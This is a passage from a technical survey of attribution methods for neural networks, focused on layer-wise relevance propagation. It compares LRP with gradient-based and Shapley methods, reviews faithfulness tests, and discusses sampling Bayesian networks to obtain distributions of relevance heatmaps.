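In ReLU networks, LRP-0 matches gradient times input, and so does LRP-ε if ε is negligible. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) uses this result to show that LRP-ε assigns each feature only its own first-order term in a Taylor expansion. Ali and colleagues instead write gradient times input as a set of LRP rules to locate where relevance disappears in a transformer.

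Matching integrated gradients requires a further condition. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) proves that integrated gradients with a zero baseline equals gradient times input if scaling the input by a positive number scales the output by the same number. ReLU networks without biases have this property. For example, doubling the input $(1, 2)$ doubles the output from 2 to 4.

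The results no longer match if $h_1$ has a bias of −1. LRP-0 still gives −4 and 6, but integrated gradients gives −4.5 and 5.5 because $h_1$ outputs zero for the first quarter of the path. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule also gives −4.5 and 5.5. According to Ancona and colleagues, LRP-ε equals this form of DeepLIFT with a zero reference if the network has no biases and every activation function is zero at zero, as ReLU and the hyperbolic tangent are.

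None of these results covers the gamma rule, the alpha-beta rule, or a composite that uses either. The gamma rule's tendency to approach Shapley values as γ grows has only been observed in trained networks. On the worked network, the rule matches the Shapley values at γ ≈ 0.14 but overshoots them at larger γ, so a user can't rely on this tendency to choose γ.

### Formal properties and cost

Completeness means that the scores add up to the difference between the network's output for the input and its output for the baseline. Implementation invariance means that a method gives the same scores for any two networks that produce the same output for every input. The last property in the comparison is that a feature that never affects the output always receives a score of zero.

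| Method | Complete | Baseline | Implementation invariant | Zero for unused features | Passes through the network | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | No | None | Yes | Yes | 1 backward | Gradients |
| SmoothGrad | No | None | Yes | Yes | 1 backward per noisy copy | Gradients |
| Gradient times input | ReLU without biases | Zero | Yes | Yes | 1 backward | Gradients |
| Integrated gradients | Yes | Chosen | Yes | Yes | 20–300 backward | Gradients |
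| Shapley values | Yes | Chosen | Yes | Yes | $2^d$ forward | Outputs |
| Removing one feature | No | Chosen | Yes | Yes | $d + 1$ forward | Outputs |
| DeepLIFT | Yes, with exceptions | Chosen | No | No | 1 backward, 1 extra forward | Every layer |
| Grad-CAM | No | None | No | No | 1 partial backward | One layer and its gradients |
| LRP | Depends on rule and biases | Fixed by the rule | Not in general | Not in general | 1 backward | Every layer |

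The choice of baseline can greatly change the result of integrated gradients. With a baseline of $(1, 0)$ instead of $(0, 0)$, the method attributes 0 to $x_1$ and 6 to $x_2$ in the worked network, because only $x_2$ differs from the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that carries no signal and for which the network's output is near zero, such as a black image for object recognition. For DNA sequences, Shrikumar and colleagues used the expected frequency of each letter as the baseline.

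*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists SmoothGrad and SHAP as implementation invariant, and DeepLIFT and LRP as not. The evidence is an example by Sundararajan and colleagues with two networks:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big), \qquad g = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big).$$

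The networks $f$ and $g$ always have the same output, which is 1 at $(3, 1)$. Integrated gradients assigns the two inputs 1.5 and −0.5 in both networks. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule assigns them 1.5 and −0.5 in $f$ but 2 and −1 in $g$. The Rescale rule also fails the test for unused features, since the network $f - g$ always outputs zero but the rule assigns its inputs −0.5 and 0.5.

LRP-0 gives the same two pairs of scores as DeepLIFT if its denominators leave out the biases. If they include the biases, it gives 3 and −1 for both networks, as gradient times input does. Even with the biases included, LRP's gamma rule at γ = 1 gives the two networks different scores, 1.5 and −0.25 for $f$ and 1.6 and −0.33 for $g$.

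In a Bayesian neural network, two posterior samples can have different weights but compute the same function. LRP could still produce different heatmaps for them, which would make the relevance distribution wider than differences between the functions can explain.

Computation time matters more when there are many networks to explain. With 100 posterior samples, LRP needs 100 backward passes, while integrated gradients with 50 steps needs 5,000. *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* limits exact Shapley values to about 15 to 20 features for most problems. Sampling feature orders avoids the exponential number of runs, but a single order still takes 10,000 runs for an image of 100 by 100 pixels. Sampling also adds random variation to the scores, which a user could mistake for disagreement between networks.

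### Checking a taxonomy's verdicts on LRP

LRP scores do not always add up to the network's output. On the worked network, which outputs 2, they add up to 1.47 with LRP-ε and to 6 with common implementations of the alpha-beta rule (α = 2, β = 1). With LRP-0 they add up to exactly 2, but only because the network has no biases. These results do not support the general claim in Sarpong and Commey's July 2026 taxonomy of method properties that LRP satisfies conservation by construction, and therefore completeness.

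The LRP-0 scores jump when $h_2$ switches off, although the taxonomy also marks LRP as continuous and linear without conditions. Integrated gradients has the same mark for continuity, and its scores jump in the same way here.

Linearity means that the scores for a weighted sum of two functions are the weighted sum of their separate scores. With γ = 1, explaining $h_1$ gives 2 and 2, and explaining $-2h_2$ gives −3 and 1. These add up to −1 and 3, but the scores for $y = h_1 - 2h_2$ are 0.33 and 1.67. LRP-0 passes this test and the gamma rule avoids the jump, so on this network the two marks hold for different rules. (A heatmap for the difference between two logits is still exact, because no rule applies to the subtraction.)

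Sarpong and Commey are right to warn that LRP can give relevance to an unused feature. Take

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1),$$

with a separate hidden neuron for each term. The first two terms cancel, so $x_2$ has no effect. At $(1, 1)$, LRP-0 gives it zero, but the gamma rule with γ = 1 gives it 0.25 of an output of 1.

Two other entries need correction. Sarpong and Commey state that LRP-ε stops matching gradient times input when a network has biases, but the two still match if the LRP-ε denominators include the biases. They also list LRP as passing a test that replaces trained weights with random ones, citing evidence for LRP-ε, but *When Explanations Lie* reports that LRP failed such a test and DeepLIFT passed.

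### Choosing a method for the question

The gradient shows how to change a prediction slightly, and SmoothGrad is the better choice if the gradient is erratic. Removing one feature directly shows what happens when only that feature is missing, for example because a sensor has failed. This method is misleading when features can replace each other. If either of two features is enough to produce the output, removing one changes nothing, so both score zero, whereas Shapley values give each half the credit.

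Shapley values and integrated gradients both divide the difference between a prediction and a meaningful baseline among the input features. Shapley values suit problems with few features, or cases where only the outputs are available. Integrated gradients scales to images but treats interactions differently. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1, 3)$, it gives the whole output to $x_1$, while Shapley values divide it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective. Grad-CAM is enough to find the region of a photograph that supports a class.

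LRP is most useful for following evidence through the hidden layers, or for explaining many networks with little computation. In a ReLU network, gradient times input gives the same input scores as using LRP-0 throughout, and it takes less code. The gamma rule and composites give different scores, so using them needs to be justified by tests on the network in question.

In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) checked the differences between attribution methods against known physics. They trained a ReLU network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that produce chaotic motion, and used the equations to derive the attribution scores each family of methods should return. They needed separate reference scores for gradients, for methods with a built-in baseline such as LRP, and for methods with a chosen baseline such as integrated gradients.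 The network's attribution scores could be furthest from these references where its forecasts were most accurate, so an accurate forecast does not guarantee that the network has learned the right relationships.

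## Testing whether a heatmap is faithful to the network

A faithful heatmap reflects what the network uses to make its prediction. Researchers cannot judge this by eye, because a heatmap that highlights the castle in a photograph matches what a person expects even if the network recognised the castle by the lake around it. For most networks, nobody can derive the correct heatmap from known equations either, so researchers test faithfulness indirectly, by altering the input, by setting a task whose relevant features they know, or by altering the network.

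### Removing the most relevant features first

Pixel-flipping removes features from most to least relevant and records how fast the output falls. Bach and colleagues flipped single black-and-white pixels. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended the test to colour photographs:

1. Compute the heatmap for the predicted class and rank the regions of the image by relevance.
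2. Replace the most relevant region with other values.
3. Run the network again and record the class score.
4. Continue with the next region, keeping the earlier replacements.

If $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ replacements, the area over the perturbation curve is the average drop in the score:

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1} \sum_{k=0}^{L} \Big( f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \Big).$$

A higher AOPC means the heatmap ranked the important regions first. In the two-input network at $x = (1, 2)$, LRP-0 ranks $x_2$ above $x_1$. Setting $x_2$ to zero changes the output from 2 to −4, and then setting $x_1$ to zero as well changes it to 0. The drops from the original output are 0 before any change, then 6 and 2, so the AOPC is their mean, 2.67. Setting $x_1$ to zero first gives an AOPC of 0.67.

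The pixel-flipping score, AOPC, depends only on how the heatmap ranks the inputs by relevance. LRP-0 gives $x_1$ a relevance of −4 and the gamma rule with γ = 1 gives it 0.33, but both rank $x_2$ first and so get the same AOPC. Pixel-flipping therefore cannot show which sign is correct.

It also depends on the replacement value. Suppose again that both inputs lie between 0 and 3:

| Replacement | Drop after replacing $x_1$ | Drop after replacing $x_2$ |
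|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 3 | 8 | −3 |
| Random value from 0 to 3 (average) | 2.44 | 1.50 |

Replacing inputs with zeros favours the heatmap that ranks $x_2$ first, while the other two replacements favour one that ranks $x_1$ first. So the same LRP-0 heatmap can pass or fail on the same network, depending on the replacement. Samek and colleagues chose random values because they wanted a region to count as relevant if replacing it in arbitrary ways lowers the score.

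They tested 5,040 images from each of three datasets and replaced the 100 most relevant squares of 9 by 9 pixels, about 16% of each image. On all three datasets, LRP had a higher AOPC than the size of the gradient or deconvolution, an older method that passes back only positive signals. The epsilon rule did slightly better than the alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = 1. In a separate experiment, the AOPC rose as a network trained. A difference in AOPC between two networks, such as two posterior samples, may therefore reflect the networks rather than the quality of their heatmaps. Bykov and colleagues also used pixel-flipping to score heatmaps from Bayesian networks.

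### Altered images and retraining

A photograph with dozens of noisy squares looks unlike anything in the training data, so the network's score for the class may fall because the image is unusual rather than because it has lost the evidence for that class. Sarpong and Commey trace implausible explanations from occlusion, SHAP and LIME to the same problem. An explanation method that relies on unrealistic images could do well in a test that uses similar ones.

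Removing pixels can lower a network's accuracy because the altered images differ from those it was trained on. Remove and Retrain, a test by Hooker and colleagues, addresses this by training a new network on altered images. The test replaces the pixels that the heatmap marks as most relevant in every training image with the average colour, then measures the new network's accuracy on images altered in the same way. If accuracy falls further than it does after replacing random pixels, the heatmaps identified useful information.

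Retraining tests which features carry information about the label, but the network that produced the heatmaps may use only some of them. Suppose an X-ray classifier relies on a watermark, although the lungs would reveal the disease just as well. If the watermark is removed, the retrained network can learn to use the lungs, and its accuracy stays high. A heatmap that correctly highlighted the watermark then gets a poor score.

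Other fixes alter the input more gently. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) replaced patches with blurred copies, which removes texture but keeps the colours, though they still call the result partially implausible. For weather data, Higgs and colleagues suggest changing physically linked variables together, because changing one alone can create a state the atmosphere could never reach.

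### Questions about pictures of simple objects

Another approach uses unaltered images and a task where the relevant region is known. For *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) generated 10,000 pictures with three to ten simple objects on a grey surface. They added 39,761 questions about a single object, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", and 100,000 more complex ones. For each question, a mask marks the pixels of the objects needed to answer it.

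Relevance mass accuracy is the share of the total relevance that lies inside the mask:

$$\text{mass accuracy} = \frac{\sum_{p \in \text{mask}} R_p}{\sum_p R_p}.$$

It resembles the measure $\mu$ that Kohlbrenner and colleagues used, but with an exact outline instead of a box. Relevance rank accuracy is the fraction of the $K$ most relevant pixels that lie inside the mask, where $K$ is the number of pixels in the mask. Localisation AUC, a third common measure, is the probability that a random pixel inside the mask has more relevance than a random pixel outside it, with ties counting half. A random ranking gives about 0.5 and a perfect one gives 1.

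These measures can differ widely. Suppose 100 pixels inside the mask have a relevance of 2 each and 9,900 pixels outside have a relevance of 1 each. Every pixel inside the mask ranks above every pixel outside it, so the rank accuracy and the AUC are both 1. The mass accuracy is only 0.02, because nearly all the relevance lies on the background.

Arras and colleagues trained a network that answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly, and they evaluated heatmaps only for correct answers. The table gives average scores for the simple questions, and for complex questions that do not involve counting:

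| Method | Simple, mass | Simple, rank | Complex, mass | Complex, rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, α = 1, with the $z^B$-rule for pixels | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| LRP, α = 1 in every layer | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
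| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.22 |

On the simple questions, LRP placed 96% of the relevance mass on objects, so most of the relevance that missed the right object fell on another one. LRP's performance depends heavily on the rule. The epsilon rule performed very poorly when used in every layer, and using it in all the fully connected layers of a composite was consistently worse than using α = 1 in every layer. Integrated gradients was just as sensitive to its baseline. Its mass accuracy on the simple questions fell from 0.71 to 0.27 when the baseline was a black image instead of the average colour.

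These are best-case scores, because Arras and colleagues chose each method's settings on the simple questions of the same benchmark. They also had to combine the three colour channels into one positive number per pixel, and the combinations that gave the best mass accuracy squared the relevances, which favours concentrated heatmaps. If one pixel inside the mask has a relevance of 3 and one outside has 1, squaring raises the mass accuracy from 0.75 to 0.9. LRP's 0.85 therefore does not mean that 85% of the original relevance was on the right object.

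The benchmark assumes that the network uses the object the question is about. Arras and colleagues checked this with questions about colour, whose answers depend only on the object itself, and LRP's mass accuracy was similar at 0.87. For questions about shape, the network could also use shadows, which the masks leave out. A heatmap also has to do more than highlight the right object to explain an answer. In a similar task, Sixt and Landgraf found that $z^+$ heatmaps changed with the question but barely changed with the answer being explained.

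### A system with known equations

The Lorenz-63 system allows a test of signed scores instead of locations. Its state has three variables that follow

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \sigma(y - x), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = x(\rho - z) - y, \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = xy - \beta z.$$

Higgs and colleagues trained their network to forecast the state 0.25 time units ahead. From the equations, one can compute the matrix $M$, whose entry $M_{ij}$ tells how a slight change in variable $i$ now affects variable $j$ at the forecast time. Write $s_i$ for the current value of variable $i$ and $s'_i$ for its baseline value. Each family of methods then has its own reference:

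| Family | Reference score |
|---|---|
| Gradient | $M_{ij}$ |
| Gradient times input, LRP | $s_i M_{ij}$ |
| Integrated gradients, Shapley values | $(s_i - s'_i)$ times the average of $M_{ij}$ on the path from the baseline |

Higgs and colleagues compared each method's scores with the reference for its own family of methods. The scores had the correct sign in 90% to 100% of cases. Their sizes had correlations of 0.86 to 0.99 with the reference, except for the alpha-beta rule with α = 1. The correlations fell to between 0.19 and 0.33 when the reference came from another family. Comparing an LRP heatmap with the true gradient would therefore make LRP look inaccurate, because the two measure different things.

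LRP scores from the epsilon and gamma rules both had a correlation of 0.95 with gradient times input, compared with 0.68 for the alpha-beta rule. This is a limited test of the gamma and alpha-beta rules, since Higgs and colleagues used them in only one layer and the epsilon rule in the others.

The references describe the physics rather than the network, so if LRP disagrees with them, either the heatmap is unfaithful or the network has learned the wrong relationships. The plain gradient helps to separate the two because it is exact for the network. Where the gradient also departs from $M$, the error is in the network. Three inputs are far fewer than the thousands of pixels in a photograph, so these results cannot be used to rank LRP rules for image networks.

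### Replacing trained weights with random ones

If a heatmap depends on what the network has learned, removing what it has learned should change the heatmap. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues tested this by replacing trained weights with random ones and comparing the heatmaps before and after. They randomized the layers either cumulatively, from the output down, or one at a time while keeping the others trained. In a second test, they compared heatmaps from the original network with those from a network trained on shuffled labels. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), they measured similarity with rank correlation, the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images, and a comparison of local edge directions.

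Guided Backprop failed the randomization test, although its heatmaps look sharp and convincing. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf found that a bug in the original code had exaggerated the failure in the early layers. But they confirmed that Guided Backprop's heatmaps stay the same when the last layer is randomized, and they found that several LRP rules also fail the test.

If a heatmap stays the same when the last layer's weights change, it cannot explain why the network chose one class over another, because that layer determines which class the network predicts. Passing this test is much weaker evidence that a heatmap is faithful, since a method that returned the gradient of the wrong class would also pass.

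### Why some rules ignore the later layers

A small example shows how the $z^+$-rule's non-negative matrices erase the difference between starting points. Suppose that two neurons in every layer divide their relevance according to

$$Z = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.4 \\ 0.4 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix},$$

where each column holds the shares that one upper neuron sends down. If all the relevance starts at the first neuron, it is divided 0.6 to 0.4 after one layer, 0.504 to 0.496 after three and 0.5002 to 0.4998 after five. If it starts at the second neuron, the result after five layers is 0.4998 to 0.5002. The two starting points have become nearly indistinguishable.

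*When Explanations Lie* proves this for long products of non-negative matrices, under mild conditions. The columns of the first matrix span a cone, and every further multiplication produces columns inside that cone. The cone shrinks until all the columns point in the same direction $c$, and the product approaches a matrix of rank one:

$$Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n \approx c\,\gamma^\top, \qquad \text{so} \qquad (c\,\gamma^\top)\, v = (\gamma^\top v)\, c.$$

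Here $v$ is the relevance at the top, and $\gamma$ is a fixed vector, unrelated to the parameter of the gamma rule. The heatmap has the pattern $c$ for any $v$, and the top layers affect only the number that multiplies $c$.

Negative entries can prevent this. With 1.5 on the diagonal of $Z$ and −0.5 elsewhere, relevance that starts at the first neuron becomes 4.5 and −3.5 after three layers. If it starts at the second, the result is −3.5 and 4.5. The scores grow in magnitude with every layer, and so does the difference between the two results, which helps to explain why LRP-0 heatmaps look noisy in deep networks.

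Sixt, Granz and Landgraf measured the effect by starting the backward pass from two random sets of relevance scores and computing the cosine similarity of the results, which is 1 if the two results have the same pattern. They used 200 images per network.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| α = 1, β = 0 | Converges fastest, to above 0.999999 even in a six-layer network |
| α = 2, β = 1 | Converges |
| α = 5, β = 4 | Converges less on VGG-16, but considerably on the deeper ResNet-50 |
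| LRP-0 | Does not converge |
| Composite of LRP-0 (fully connected layers) and alpha-beta (convolutional layers) | Keeps coarse differences between regions on VGG-16, converges on ResNet-50 |
| DeepLIFT | Does not converge |

The epsilon rule with a negligible ε also avoids convergence in ReLU networks, because it equals gradient times input. The convergence proof doesn't cover the gamma rule, because that rule's matrices can keep negative entries. Convolutional layers converge more slowly than fully connected ones, because each neuron receives relevance from only a small region.

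If posterior samples of a Bayesian network differ mainly in their top layers, a converging rule gives them almost the same heatmap. The relevance distribution then looks narrow even if the sampled networks predict different classes.

### The dispute over randomisation tests

Binder and colleagues, including five of the researchers who introduced LRP, noticed that the tests give conflicting results. When they blurred the most relevant patches of ImageNet photographs, Guided Backprop and several LRP variants clearly outperformed the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. But Guided Backprop and LRP did poorly when the researchers randomised the weights.

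Part of the explanation is that SSIM rewards noise. For two heatmaps $A$ and $B$, it contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2},$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a small constant. If the heatmaps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and the factor is tiny. A method that drew a random heatmap every time would get an excellent score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so some of their apparent sensitivity to the weights may be noise as well.

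Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful heatmap should stay partly the same when a layer's weights are randomised. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, no set of weights above them can make the grass relevant. Skip connections also carry activations past a layer, so randomising that layer may hardly change the output. In ResNet-34, the logits before and after randomising one such layer were strongly correlated, and the LRP heatmap barely changed.

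Strongly active neurons also tend to stay influential under random weights. A theorem in the paper shows that if one of two equal-sized groups of neurons has activations at least ten times as large as the other's, the chance that the weaker group contributes more than a positive contribution from the stronger group is at most about 3%. Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether randomisation affects a heatmap at all, but should not be used to rank methods that pass.

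The outcome also depends on the details of the test. Binder and colleagues point to an earlier finding that integrated gradients fails when the test uses absolute values but passes with signed scores. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the task matters too. Both the gradient and Guided Backprop passed on pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the label.

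These objections weaken rankings based on SSIM after randomisation but do not refute the convergence result. The cosine test changes only the relevance at the top and leaves every weight and activation in place, so noise cannot explain why two different starting points produce the same heatmap. Arras and colleagues reply that convergence did not harm LRP's results in their 12-layer network, and suggest that it may dominate only in much deeper ones. But the question enters their network partway up and changes the activations, so a heatmap can highlight the right object even if it does not depend on the layers that determine the answer. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) similarly proposes that such heatmaps show which input information the network uses rather than how much each input contributes to the score.

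The same split appeared in Gibaru and Nyiri's comparison, where the $z^+$-rule beat LRP-0 in the patch-blurring test but only LRP-0 distinguished between classes. Photographs often contain one main object, and covering it lowers the score whether or not the heatmap is specific to the class. Pixel-flipping is therefore a more reliable test of whether a heatmap shows where the evidence is than of whether it shows why the network preferred one class to another. To test the latter, it makes sense to measure the difference between the two classes' logits while removing pixels, and to check that the heatmap changes with the class.

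### Do the impossibility theorems apply to LRP?

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines whether we can tell from a feature's score what happens when the feature changes. The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. Linear here means only that if the model is a sum of functions that each depend on one feature, every feature gets the score its own function would get alone.

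For any two behaviours near an input, such as the output rising or falling with a feature, a rich enough class of models contains models with each behaviour that give the feature the same score. No rule for interpreting the score can therefore have a better worst-case guarantee than random guessing about which behaviour the model has. The scores are ambiguous because they also depend on the model's behaviour far from the input, on the way to the baseline. The gradient avoids this problem for sufficiently small changes, since it describes only the model's behaviour immediately around the input.

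The theorem does not cover LRP in general. LRP-0 is not complete in networks with biases, because the biases absorb relevance. Without biases, it is complete for a zero baseline, but such networks are too restricted for the theorem, because doubling their input always doubles their output. In a ReLU network, dividing an LRP-0 score by its nonzero input value also gives the gradient, so LRP-0 is as useful as the gradient for answering questions about small changes.

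The gamma and alpha-beta rules are not linear. For $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ at $(3, 1)$, attributing each term separately gives scores of 3 and −1. But applied to the whole function, the gamma rule with γ = 1 gives 2.4 and −0.4, and the alpha-beta rule with α = 1 gives 2 and 0. These rules can also give different scores for two networks that compute the same function, whereas Bilodeau and colleagues define an attribution method as depending only on the function.

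Escaping the theorem does not make these rules reliable. Keep the hidden neurons of the two-input network, but change its output to

$$y' = \tfrac{4}{7} h_1 - \tfrac{2}{7} h_2.$$

At $(1, 2)$, both networks output 2, and the alpha-beta rule with α = 1 assigns both inputs a relevance of 1 in each network. Yet a slight increase in $x_1$ lowers the original network's output at a rate of 4 and raises the new network's output at a rate of 0.29. The heatmaps are identical despite this difference, which is the kind of failure the theorem describes.

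Bilodeau and colleagues also trained networks on eight real datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing at telling whether increasing a feature would raise the output. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on tabular data, but on images every method tested was comparable to guessing. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that, even for very simple functions, a single group of correlated features can make accurate scores for individual features impossible, although scores for whole groups can still be accurate.

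Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model many times to answer it. For example, one can test whether a larger $x_1$ would raise the output by increasing $x_1$ and rerunning the model. LRP is more useful for choosing which of thousands of pixels to test this way.

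## Drawing a sample of networks from a Bayesian posterior

Combining LRP with a Bayesian neural network requires no new propagation rule, because every posterior sample is an ordinary network with fixed weights. Bykov and colleagues write the relevance of an input $x$ as a function $R(x; W)$ of the weights, so each draw of weights yields one heatmap:

$$W_m \sim p(W \mid \mathcal{D}), \qquad R_m = R(x; W_m), \qquad m = 1, \ldots, M.$$

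In practice, this is a loop:

1. Draw a set of weights $W_m$.
2. Run the input forward through the network with these weights.
3. Apply LRP to the chosen logit, using the same weights and the activations from step 2.
4. Store the heatmap and start again, until there are $M$ heatmaps.

The heatmaps for all the sampled networks have to explain the same class and use the same propagation rules. If each heatmap explained the class its own network predicted, some might be for "castle" and others for "church", and the differences between them would not show uncertainty about either class.

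The methods differ in step 1. Weights that fit the data well form separate regions, called modes, with poorly fitting weights in between. Networks from different modes can use different features to reach the same prediction, so a method that samples from only one mode can miss some of those features.

| Source of networks | Training required | Modes | Practical reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| MC dropout | None, if the network was trained with dropout | One | Any network with dropout layers |
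| Laplace approximation | None | One | Large networks, usually for the last layer only |
| Variational inference | One special training run | Usually one | Language models with over 100 million weights |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | Very long sampling runs | Several in principle | Small networks, or research on supercomputers |
| Deep ensemble | One ordinary run per network | Several | Any network one can afford to train repeatedly |

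### What dropout does to relevance

During training, dropout switches off a random set of neurons at each step, which keeps the network from depending too much on any one neuron. MC dropout also does this at test time, and each random choice of neurons, called a mask, defines one posterior sample. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) describes the resulting posterior as a set of on-off switches applied to a single trained set of weights.

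A dropped neuron has an activation of zero, so it receives no relevance under LRP-0, which gives each neuron a share proportional to its activation. The same is true under the epsilon, gamma and alpha-beta rules. The flat rule ignores activations, so a program that uses it in a layer with dropout must also apply the mask during the backward pass.

Take the two-input network at $x = (1, 2)$ and drop each hidden neuron with a probability of 0.5. The usual implementation doubles the neurons that remain, to keep the average signal unchanged. There are four equally likely masks, and LRP-0 gives:

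| Neurons kept | Output | Relevance of $x_1$ | Relevance of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ and $h_2$ | 4 | −8 | 12 |
| $h_1$ only | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| $h_2$ only | −4 | −12 | 8 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average relevances are −4 and 6, as in the network without dropout, but $x_1$ has positive relevance when only $h_1$ remains. The standard deviation of the relevance of $x_1$ is 6.3. With the same data and weights but a dropout rate of 0.1, it would be 2.1. The spread therefore depends on the dropout rate, which the user chose.

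*Enhancing Monte Carlo Dropout Performance for Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) likewise reports that the method depends heavily on the dropout rate. The rate is hard to choose because, as Gillis and Trappenberg point out, it also controls how strongly dropout regularises the network during training. They also say that the sampled networks are highly correlated and tend to underestimate epistemic uncertainty, especially for inputs far from the training data.

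### The fixed layers of VGG-16

VGG-16 has 13 convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. In *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) used dropout only in the first two fully connected layers, with a rate of 0.5. Samples drawn by applying MC dropout to the pretrained network therefore have the same convolutional activations for a given image and differ only in how the fully connected layers combine them.

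MC dropout assigns no uncertainty to the weights in the convolutional layers. These are only about 15 million of the network's 138 million weights, but they turn pixels into visual features. The spread of a pixel's relevance therefore cannot show whether a network with different convolutional weights would have responded to that pixel at all.

Keeping some layers fixed doesn't necessarily make the predictions worse. In *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?*, Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues (2022) tested four inference methods on eight datasets and found no systematic benefit from making all the weights random. In one small network, sampling only the first layer's weights represented the uncertainty as well as sampling all of them, and was about seven times faster. These comparisons of predictions did not cover heatmaps.

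In their 2021 pathology experiment, Bykov and colleagues trained a VGG-16 with additional dropout after the first and third max-pooling layers. The extra dropout makes most of the convolutional activations vary too, but it requires retraining. It also prevents a direct comparison between the spread of these heatmaps and the spread of those from the standard pretrained network.

### Gaussian approximations around one solution

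The Laplace approximation starts from a trained network with weights $\hat{W}$ and places a Gaussian distribution around them:

$$q(W) = \mathcal{N}\big(\hat{W},\, H^{-1}\big).$$

$H$ is the curvature of the negative log posterior at $\hat{W}$, which measures how quickly the fit worsens as the weights move away from $\hat{W}$. For a single weight, a curvature of 4 gives a standard deviation of 0.5, and a curvature of 0.25 gives 2. The method varies a weight more when the data determine it less closely.

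The network doesn't need retraining, but the full matrix $H$ for VGG-16 would have about $1.9 \times 10^{16}$ entries. Common shortcuts describe each layer's curvature with two much smaller matrices or treat only the last layer as random. Gillis and Trappenberg note that a last-layer approximation ignores uncertainty about the features. It also restricts how heatmaps can vary even more than MC dropout does in VGG-16, because every hidden activation is the same in every sampled network.

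Variational inference instead trains the distribution itself. It chooses a simple family of distributions $q$, often an independent Gaussian for each weight, and minimises

$$\lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{q(W)}\big[\ell(W)\big] + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(W) \,\|\, p(W)\big).$$

The first term is the average training loss $\ell$ of networks drawn from $q$, and the second keeps $q$ close to the prior. Each weight has a mean and a variance, which doubles the number of parameters to learn. Treating the weights as independent also discards combinations of weight changes that would leave the network's output nearly the same.

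Variational inference took too much computation for large networks until IVON, an optimiser that estimates the curvature from ordinary gradients. According to *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (2026), IVON needs about as much computation as Adam, a standard optimiser. *SVRG and Beyond via Posterior Correction* (2025) uses it to train GPT-2, with 125 million weights, from scratch on 50 billion tokens. *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning* (2025) applies it to larger language models through LoRA, which trains small added matrices while the original weights stay fixed. This improved accuracy and calibration over ordinary training and a Laplace approximation. Heatmaps from such a model would still leave out uncertainty about the original weights.

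IVON sometimes fails to train. *Direct Message Approximation (DMA)* (2026) reports that IVON diverged for 14 of 20 random starts on a network with only 83 weights, even with settings chosen by an exhaustive search. That paper proposes a competing method, and a result from such a small network is weak evidence about GPT-2, but users should check that training has worked before interpreting any heatmaps.

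The spread also depends on $\lambda$, much as it depends on the dropout rate in MC dropout. In IVON, quadrupling $\lambda$ halves each weight's standard deviation if the curvature stays the same. *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (2026) lowers $\lambda$ to get more varied behaviour from language models during reinforcement learning.

### Reaching several solutions

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) treats the weights as the position of a ball on a landscape that is lower where the posterior probability is higher. It gives the ball a random push, simulates its motion, records where it ends up and pushes it again. If this continues long enough, the recorded positions are distributed according to the true posterior. But each step of the motion requires a gradient over the entire training set.

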